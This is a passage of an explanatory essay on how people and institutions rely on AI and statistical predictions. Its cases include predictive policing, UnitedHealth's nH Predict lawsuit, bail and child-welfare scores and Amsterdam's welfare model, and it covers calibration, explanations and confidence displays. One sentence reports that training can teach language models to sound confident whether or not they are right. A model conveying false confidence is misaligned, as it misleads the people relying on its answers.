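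Survey questions and people's decisions also concern different things. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI may be thinking of lost jobs, surveillance or fake videos. When she asks a chatbot about a rash, she is judging one answer, which probably looks plausible. Even answers about a specific system may not predict people's decisions well, as Vinas and colleagues found when they asked physicians how reliable the AI's labels were.

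The surveys also don't establish how much of this reliance is excessive. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to search 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents for cases where people had relied on AI without adequate checks. The number of these cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, but their share of all incidents didn't show the same growth. The database includes only reported failures, so it leaves out the times people relied on AI and it was right.

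Whether it is reasonable to accept an answer without checking depends on how often the system is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how long a check would take. An employee who accepts a synonym from a chatbot and a nurse who accepts a drug dose from one would both count among the 66% who had relied on AI without checking.

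## How do institutions come to act on weak predictions?

People in experiments choose how much to rely on a prediction. A benefits clerk has no such choice if a rule requires her to refer every claim that scores above 0.8. An institution can therefore act on weak predictions even if nobody who works there trusts them very much.

### Buying on the vendor's figures

In 2018 the police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, subscribed to software from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, that forecast where crimes would happen each day. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of these forecasts with the town's crime reports. Each forecast named a type of crime and a place that the police did not patrol at the time. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of that type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated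 assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

The software was closer to a simple statistical formula than to modern machine learning. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, calls it machine learning but also compares it to programs that predict earthquake aftershocks, which is a better description. In a version that the company's founders helped to publish, the map consists of small squares, and the expected rate of crime in each square is

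rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, the sum covers past crimes in that square, t is the time since each crime, and θ and ω are constants fitted to past data. Each new crime raises the forecast for its square, and the effect fades over the following days.

In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested a crime-prediction formula in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. It predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Two of the researchers had co-founded the predictive-policing company PredPol, but the figure may well be accurate. It could still mislead a buyer, because it doesn't show how often either method succeeds. If an analyst picks the right square once in 400 attempts, a method twice as good picks it once in 200. An officer who visited one predicted square per shift would then go most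 of a working year, on average, between correct predictions.

A low success rate doesn't prove that the forecasts were worse than guessing, because the base rate is also very low. A town of six square miles, about the size of Plainfield, contains roughly 670 squares 500 feet on each side. If residents report a burglary somewhere in town every two days, a square chosen at random has a 0.07% chance of a burglary on a given day, so a success rate of 0.1% would be slightly better than chance. Forecasts with that success rate would still be nearly useless for deciding where to send a patrol car.

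The forecasts may not have affected policing in Plainfield much. A police captain told The Markup that the department had hoped they would help reduce crime. The captain said that officers rarely used the software, if at all, and that the department dropped it for this reason. It is also unclear whether Plainfield was typical, since it was the only one of 38 departments that gave the journalists its records.

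The police department could have measured the forecasts' success rate itself within a few weeks by comparing them with its own crime reports. Hospitals could also have tested Epic's sepsis model, which many adopted before anyone had tested it independently. But testing takes staff time and some statistical knowledge, while the vendor supplies its own figures for free.

### Treating a prediction as a decision

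Even an accurate prediction may be a poor basis for a decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine what happens when an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then decides what to do with that person on the basis of the prediction. They call this practice predictive optimization. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and her co-authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems, and found that the same seven flaws applied to each. In the benefits office, the flaws would look like this:

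- The score predicts an overpayment but not whether an investigation would do any good.
- The office cares about fraud, but its records show overpayments, some of which were honest mistakes.
- New claims may differ from the old ones in the training data.
- The outcome may depend on events that nobody can foresee, such as a separation.
- The model may be less accurate for some groups, and adjusting it can't fully solve the problem.
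- Applicants need a way to challenge the score, and handling their challenges uses up the staff time that the model was supposed to save.
- Applicants may learn what lowers the score and change their answers without becoming any less likely to receive an overpayment.

Wisconsin's schools illustrate the first flaw. The state uses a machine-learning system to predict which pupils will drop out, so that schools can help them. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of its records and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using facts about schools and districts, without scoring individual pupils. Teachers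 who already know that a pupil is struggling may gain little from a score that confirms it, especially if the school has no tutor to offer.

Wang and colleagues have varied the strength of their conclusion a little. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2022 version, and argued in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". On their website, they describe the practice as illegitimate by default unless the developer explains how a system avoids the flaws. AI as Normal Technology adds a list of 27 questions that developers and campaigners can use to check a system.

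One defense of predictive models is that human decisions have most of the same flaws. A clerk who relies on instinct also predicts an uncertain future from past cases, may also treat some groups worse, and is often harder to challenge because she leaves no formula to inspect. The New York bail study found that a model could choose whom to jail better than judges did. If the burden of proof falls only on the developer, an office may keep a worse practice merely because it is older. But the office could also do without predictions, for example by investigating a random sample of claims or every claim that lacks a payslip.

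Another reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Choosing which claims to check for errors is more like the umbrella decision, because an investigator can correct any error she finds. Choosing which pupils to tutor is more like the rain dance decision, because the pupils most likely to drop out may not be the ones tutoring would help.

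The seven flaws matter much more in some uses than in others, so they are a good list of questions but a weak basis for rejecting every system in advance. The same four researchers later contributed to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a working paper by a much larger group. It treats a deployed prediction system as a change in policy, to be judged by what happens to people after the institution introduces it.

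### Shifting responsibility to the score

Staff who are short of time or under pressure to cut costs can use a score to justify a decision that nobody then has to defend personally. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has used for its Medicare Advantage members. Most of these members are older people who receive their government health benefits through a private plan. Some need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay, and the insurer decides when to stop paying for it.

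The program uses records of past patients to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in the facility. MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018) gives the number of records as 4 million. The plaintiffs call the program artificial intelligence, and the company calls it a "data-driven care support tool". It is unclear whether it uses machine learning or a simpler statistical formula, since either could produce such estimates.

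#### What the plaintiffs allege

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial but denies the central allegation, that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

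Many news stories and social media posts say that the program has a 90% error rate, but this figure is also an allegation. The plaintiffs took it from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, two of every 1,000 denials were appealed and one or two were reversed. Nobody knows how many of the other 998 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also shows that the denial was a mistake, but not that the program misjudged the length of the stay.

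According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that managers told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the program projected. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer only if others left early. Either way, staff would have to treat the estimate as something like a quota.

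#### What investigators found

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by its majority staff, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth began using the nH Predict program in 2019, but it also handed these reviews to a contractor, naviHealth, that year, so the program is only one possible cause of the increase. In a letter to the company, Blumenthal (2025), the senator who led the investigation, acknowledges that insurers said predictive technologies did not have the final say over denials.

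*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, examines requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth, which now belongs to UnitedHealth, denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of those denials that patients appealed. This is strong evidence that naviHealth wrongly turned many people away, but weak evidence about its prediction program, nH Predict. The report doesn't mention the program, and the reversal rate for all the insurers together was almost as high, at 95%. The company also says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews by May 2023.

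#### What the company says, and where the case stands

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how naviHealth reviews a patient's stay in a facility. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by the company's examples, follow patients who have already been admitted. They can approve more care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator doubts that a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physicians decides. The company says these physicians don't rely on nH Predict.

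On this account the program still has some influence, because coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. An early review creates an early opportunity to stop paying, even if the physician who makes the decision never sees the program's estimate. Such a process could satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision, even though the program affects which patients the human considers and when.

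In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions, so the outcome need not depend on whether the program is accurate. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes the company's reply that the allegations are unfounded.

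In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, but not the source code or data. The court deferred deciding whether the program makes coverage decisions. On September 1, it gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, includes no ruling on whether the allegations are true or whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members.

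### Predictions that create their own evidence

An institution that acts on a weak prediction may later collect data that seem to confirm it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have spent more time in district A and have recorded 60 arrests there and 40 in district B. If the department divides ten patrols in proportion to recorded crime, six go to A and four go to B. If each patrol makes five arrests a month wherever it goes, police will record 30 arrests a month in A and 20 in B, which repeats the original 60/40 split even though the districts have equal crime.

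In the first month, six patrols in A make 30 arrests and four in B make 20. A again has 60% of the recorded arrests, as the model predicted, so the department sends six patrols there the next month too. A test against new arrests would show a perfect forecast every month, although the true split of crime is 50–50.

The result depends on how the department uses the records and where they come from:

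| Policy | Start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, count only arrests | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, count only arrests | 60% | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| Divide patrols in proportion, and also count 20 crimes that residents report in each district every month | 60% | 58% | 57% | 56% |

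The percentages are district A's share of all recorded crime. In the second policy, A's share grows because no police are in B to make arrests. In the third, residents report crimes whether or not police are present, so their reports slowly correct the error. The department could also correct it at once by dividing each district's new arrests by its number of patrols, which gives five arrests per patrol in both districts.

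Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome that it is meant to predict. Write D(θ) for the data that appear once an institution uses a model with settings θ, and ℓ for the model's error on a case. The model is stable at θ* if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(case; θ) over cases drawn from D(θ*)

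Retraining a stable model on the data that its own use produces can't improve it. Under the first policy above, any split is stable, including 60–40. Perdomo and his co-authors proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the error measure is well behaved. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one, because using another model might lead to smaller errors or less harm.

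For *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published PredPol formula on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was about equally common among Black and white residents, but the formula would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, and PredPol said it did not use its software to forecast drug crime. Drug records depend heavily on where police look, whereas burglary victims usually call the police themselves.

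*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) describes a field trial in Los Angeles that found less cause for concern. The share of arrests from each ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when the formula directed patrols and days when analysts did. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, and comparing days can't detect an error in the records that both methods rely on. Still, the risk of this kind of feedback should be checked in each system, since the example with residents' reports shows that the feedback can be weak or even correct itself.

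### Officials who resist

Many officials don't follow scores even after their institution has adopted them. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. The score was the total of points from a short checklist, which a clerk could add up by hand.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used more than a million criminal cases to study a law that brought risk scores into bail decisions. The law changed how judges set bail, but only slightly increased the number of defendants released before trial. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, so an estimate that assumed judges would follow the scores would have been badly wrong. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also rose slightly, so the law did not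 bring the improvement without drawbacks that some advocates had promised.

Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that similar risk scores could lead to different bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges were more likely to override the default of no money bail for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a white defendant with a similar score. Judges in counties with more white defendants also followed the new policy more.

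*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a later paper by Albright (2023), compares cases in which judges received a lenient recommendation from the state with similar cases in which they received none. Albright found that the lenient recommendations also made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases. She suggests that the recommendations protected judges' reputations, since a judge whose released defendant commits a violent crime can point out that the official policy favoured release. This is better evidence of responsibility shifting to a score than anything yet established in the UnitedHealth case, though here it led to more leniency.

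Following or overriding a score doesn't by itself show good judgment. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the accuracy of judges' overrides in another American bail system. About 90% of judges did worse than the formula when they overruled it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. Letting everyone override freely will therefore reduce an institution's accuracy on average, but forbidding overrides will remove the accuracy its best judges add.

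#### The child-welfare hotline

Staff can sometimes do better, as in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts events such as the child's removal from home within two years. The score originally came from a logistic regression fitted to the county's records on families.

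For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so some of the scores on the screen were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that workers who did not know about the fault were still less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it.

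The workers may have noticed that the score did not fit the rest of the case. They heard the caller's account and could look up many of the same records that the model used. If the screen showed 19 for a family with no history of problems, an experienced worker had reason to doubt it. Or workers may have paid little attention to the score and made decisions that happened to agree with the correct score. But De-Arteaga and her co-authors also found that workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it completely.

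The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. Such an error is much easier to notice than a correctly calculated score that gives a poor forecast of what will happen to a child. The study is therefore good evidence that staff can catch faults in the data, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which of the model's ordinary predictions will fail.

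Other research on the same hotline suggests a further benefit of letting workers disagree with the model. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20% if it had followed the model alone. The gap was 9% with workers making the decisions. This doesn't establish that the workers' decisions were more accurate, because nobody can see what would have happened to each child under the other decision.

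### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam built a model like the one in the benefits office and tested it before relying on it. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), published by MIT Technology Review, describes the project. The city wanted to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation, and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with real problems.

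Smart Check was a fairly transparent machine-learning model. It used 15 inputs, learned a separate curve for the effect of most of them, and added the effects together, so staff could see how much each input had contributed to a score. The developers left out nationality, but an early version still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. They reduced this gap by giving some training cases more weight.

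In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications for about three months. It flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those that deserved an investigation. The model was also biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city stopped the project after spending about half a million euros.

Another model might still be able to do the job. The pilot covered one design, a short period and roughly 1,600 applications, and a larger set of training cases might have helped. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, and some of its objections would have applied even to an accurate model. But the city had a clear reason to stop, because it could compare the model with its own caseworkers on current applications. The test on old cases had not revealed the new bias. The applications stayed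 with the caseworkers, who may have biases of their own, so a better model would be worth testing against them in the same way.

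## What helps a person match reliance to reliability?

The clerk can use a score of 0.82 sensibly only if about 82 in 100 claims with that score end in an overpayment. Even then, the score may not help her see which predictions to reject. Researchers have tried correcting the scores, adding information to the screen and changing when people see the advice. Several of these methods change how often people follow advice, but few reliably help them tell good advice from bad.

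### Probability calibration

Researchers call a model's probabilities calibrated if they match observed frequencies in this way. Modern neural networks tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, as Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*

To check a model, an analyst takes cases with known outcomes that the developer didn't use for training. She groups them by the probability the model gave and counts how often the outcome occurred in each group. The result is a reliability table, like this one for 1,000 invented claims:

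| Model's probability | Claims | Overpaid | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| 30% | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |

This model is overconfident at both ends. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the number of claims in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.8 percentage points.

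The average does not show the 15-point gap in the last row, which can cause real harm. Suppose the office considers a needless six-week delay four times as bad as a missed overpayment. Then referring a claim is worthwhile only if its probability of overpayment, p, is greater than 4 × (1 − p), which means above 80%. The clerk sees a prediction of 90% on each of 100 claims and refers them all. She expects to prevent 90 overpayments and needlessly delay 10 families, a net gain of 90 − 4 × 10 = 50. But she prevents only 75 and delays 25, which gives 75 − 4 × 25 = −25, a worse result than if she had approved all 100 claims.

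The clerk correctly followed a sound rule, so telling her to think harder would not have helped. The same error would not change the decision in an office that referred every claim above 60%, because 90% and 75% are both above that threshold.

#### Recalibration

Developers can usually correct the probabilities without retraining the model. They take another batch of cases with known outcomes and use it to learn a conversion from the model's number to a better one. The crudest conversion replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its row, so that 90% becomes 75%. Another method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two constants:

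corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. That 25% is higher than the 15% in the table, so in practice a program looks for the constants that best fit all the cases. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function to the observed frequencies, requiring only that a higher original number never gets a lower corrected one. It can correct more irregular errors but needs more cases.

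Nizri and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a neural network that forecast rain from Australian weather records. The calibration error fell from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Recalibration barely changes how a model ranks cases, so it can't make a weak model strong. A model that gave every claim in the table 33%, the overall rate, would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims to check. The correction holds only while new claims resemble the ones used to make it.

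Calibrating a model's predictions may not be enough to change what people do. Nizri and colleagues showed online workers a probability of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second experiment, people decided whether to approve loans. Their decisions tracked the predictions more closely only when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. If 90% feels like 80%, the system should display 90% when the calibrated figure is 80%.

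This adjustment would bring back the clerk's problem. The researchers' formula turns a calibrated 75% into about 90%, so she would again refer 100 claims that she should approve. A closer match between decisions and predictions also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. Deliberate exaggeration can still help people who give good advice too little weight. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

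### Showing confidence

In 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested whether showing a model's confidence in each prediction helps people decide when to follow it. They asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. People followed the AI's high-confidence predictions more often than its low-confidence ones, but they didn't make better decisions, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). The cases in which the AI had low confidence were hard for people too, so someone who rejected a doubtful prediction could not easily make a better one.

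The largest recent experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answers to questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources. These additions only slightly changed how people judged the answers, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. People were wary of the medical answers whatever accompanied them. Four of the six researchers list Meta, which makes chatbots, as an employer. The experiment measured opinions of the answers, and people might react differently when they have to act on one.

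People also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The benefits office could avoid some of this confusion by replacing "82% confidence" with "of 100 past claims with this score, 82 ended in an overpayment".

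Language models may also convey confidence through their wording. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, correct or not, which can teach a model to sound sure.

A single figure for a system's overall accuracy is easier to understand. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People used a source's advice more when they were told how accurate it was, and they used the more accurate sources most. An overall accuracy figure helps someone choose between sources, but not decide whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

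### Why less over-reliance can mean more under-reliance

A warning can make people reject more bad advice only because they reject more advice of every kind. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answers reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording similarly leads people to accept fewer answers but doesn't improve their accuracy.

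The clerk in the earlier example disagreed with an AI on 34 of 100 claims. The AI was right on 22 of these and she was right on 12. She switched to the AI's answer on 18 of the 22 and 9 of the 12. If the office added a banner saying that the AI makes mistakes, she might become a third less likely to switch, whether the AI's answer or her own is right. The last column shows a more useful signal, a red light that comes on for 9 of the AI's 12 errors and only 3 of its 22 correct answers. She keeps her own answer when the light is red and follows the AI otherwise.

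| | No warning | Banner on every claim | Red light on some claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that she adopts | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct AI answers that she rejects | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Final score out of 100 | 79 | 76 | 86 |

The banner prevents three errors and causes six. A warning that makes a person equally suspicious of all the AI's advice helps only if the AI is wrong in most of the cases where the two disagree. The light helps because it comes on more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

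*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures with a language model's advice. The trial tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. In some versions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

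### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people check an AI's reasoning and notice its mistakes. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and people did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence in its answer.

Recent experiments have mostly been disappointing too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, people were right only 49.8% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying the AI. The explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The more confident people were at first, the less likely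 they were to adopt an AI answer that contradicted their own.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions and how much they said they relied on the AI didn't differ whether they read why the AI was uncertain, why it had reached its verdict, or no explanation. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with the uncertainty explanation, 5.70 with the verdict explanation, and 5.78 with none.

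In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars, and explanations made them more accurate. But the explanations also made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right about 75% of the cars, following it more could raise accuracy without making anyone better at spotting its errors. This still helps people who were relying on the AI too little, but it would make them less accurate if the AI got worse.

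Explanations seem more useful when people can check them. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players had AI teammates. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports another experiment, in which source citations and contradictions within a wrong explanation were each associated with less over-reliance.

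Explanations may help less with forecasts than with claims about what a document contains now. "The declared income is lower than the payslip on page 3" is useful to the benefits clerk because she can look at page 3. "Address changes added 0.2 to the score" may describe the model accurately, but she can't use it to tell whether this family will receive an overpayment next spring.

### Answering first, or waiting

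Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some people choose an answer first, some wait for the AI's suggestion, and some click a button to see it. These obstacles, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but people liked the most effective versions least. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more than people who don't.

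In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion as methods that improved appropriate reliance. They list displays of the AI's uncertainty and two common kinds of explanation as having no effect. By their count, seven studies had positive effects, five had negative effects and six had no explicit effect. They cite only one study for the benefit of cognitive forcing, so the evidence isn't strong enough to recommend it for every workplace.

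In nearly all of these experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's prediction, so they had already done some of the thinking that cognitive forcing is meant to produce. A clerk who sees the prediction immediately may follow it more readily than they did.

The main drawback is the extra time. If the clerk needs four more minutes per claim to form her own opinion, 30 claims take two more hours. The office could reduce the extra time by hiding the score until she has answered on only a random tenth of claims, which would also give it a record of how accurate she is without the model.

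### Practice with feedback

People can learn to correct for a system's overconfidence if they see enough of its results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence in that judgment. People judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help them. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly in the first ten and last ten of 50 trials.

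| The AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant it was probably right | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to believe it only when it displayed confidence above about 75%. People accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed signal was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it failed to learn it.

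Li and Steyvers describe this learning by applying the Platt scaling equation to a person's beliefs. Her estimate of the AI's accuracy, in log-odds, is b + w × the log-odds of the displayed confidence, where b is her general trust in the AI and w is the weight she gives to its confidence. After each result, b and w change in proportion to her surprise. If she thought the AI had a 90% chance of being right and it was wrong, she lowers both.

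This kind of training seems quick, since most people took about nine minutes. But the AI was right exactly half the time, and people had no knowledge of their own to combine with its answer. They also got immediate feedback, while the clerk waits up to a year for results. The physicians who failed to notice that an AI's labels for patients were meaningless got immediate feedback too, but it showed whether the patient recovered, not whether the label was right.

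The office could shorten the wait by having clerks practise on old claims. A clerk would see the file and the score, make a decision and then learn what had happened. The trivia players improved in a similar way. When their AI teammates gave different answers, the players' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

Training becomes harder as models improve. If a model is wrong on 2% of claims, it will make about one error in 50 practice claims. A trainer can include more errors, but clerks may then expect the model to be wrong more often than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues say that better language models' errors may also be harder to detect because their answers are more convincing. An office would also have to repeat the training when it replaced the model, since the new one might fail on different claims.

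### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that is short when the model's confidence is high and long when it is low. Suppose a model gives each of ten skin conditions a probability. The developer runs it on 99 photographs not used in training and records the probability it gave to the correct condition in each. If the tenth lowest of these probabilities is 0.12, the system lists every condition with a probability of at least 0.12 for a new patient. It may list one condition for a clear photograph and four for a blurred one.

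This method also produces the university's ranges for predicted grades, but here it is applied to categories. If new patients resemble the 99 patients, the list will contain the correct condition at least 90% of the time on average. A poor or badly calibrated model can also achieve this, but usually only with longer lists.

Whether such lists help depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users: an expert who recognises the correct answer whenever it appears on the list, and someone who picks from the list at random. Suppose a system can show either a list of two conditions, which includes the correct one 90% of the time, or a list of five, which includes it 98% of the time. With the longer list, the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, but the guesser's accuracy falls from 45% to about 20%.

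Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of prediction sets for human decisions remains unclear, because their coverage guarantee has no clear connection to what the decision-maker wants. A doctor may need to know whether the chance of melanoma is 2% or 40%, which she can't learn from a list of possible diagnoses.

Two earlier trials had mixed results. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with lists of varying length than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found that such lists had no advantage over simpler displays for easy images, but helped somewhat with images unlike the model's training images.

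For a yes-or-no question, the only useful lists are "yes" and "no". A list containing both is the same as no answer.

### Systems that abstain

A system can also withhold its prediction when it is unsure. Suppose the office treats claims rated below 50% in the reliability table above as "not overpaid" and the rest as "overpaid". The system is then right on 742 of the 1,000 claims, or 74%. If it answers only for claims rated 10% or 90%, it is right on 500 of 600, or 83%.

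The office has moved 400 hard claims to the clerk without improving the model, which would have been right on 242 of them, or about 61%. Abstaining therefore helps only if the clerk can do better than 61% on these claims, perhaps by using the time saved on the others. A manager who hears only the 83% figure may also forget that the clerk handles the rest. Abstaining doesn't protect against errors in cases like the professor's broken leg, where the model's probability stays high.

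What people are told when a system abstains can also matter. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) had people classify wildlife photographs that an AI had handed over. People did best when they were told that the AI had abstained but weren't shown its prediction.

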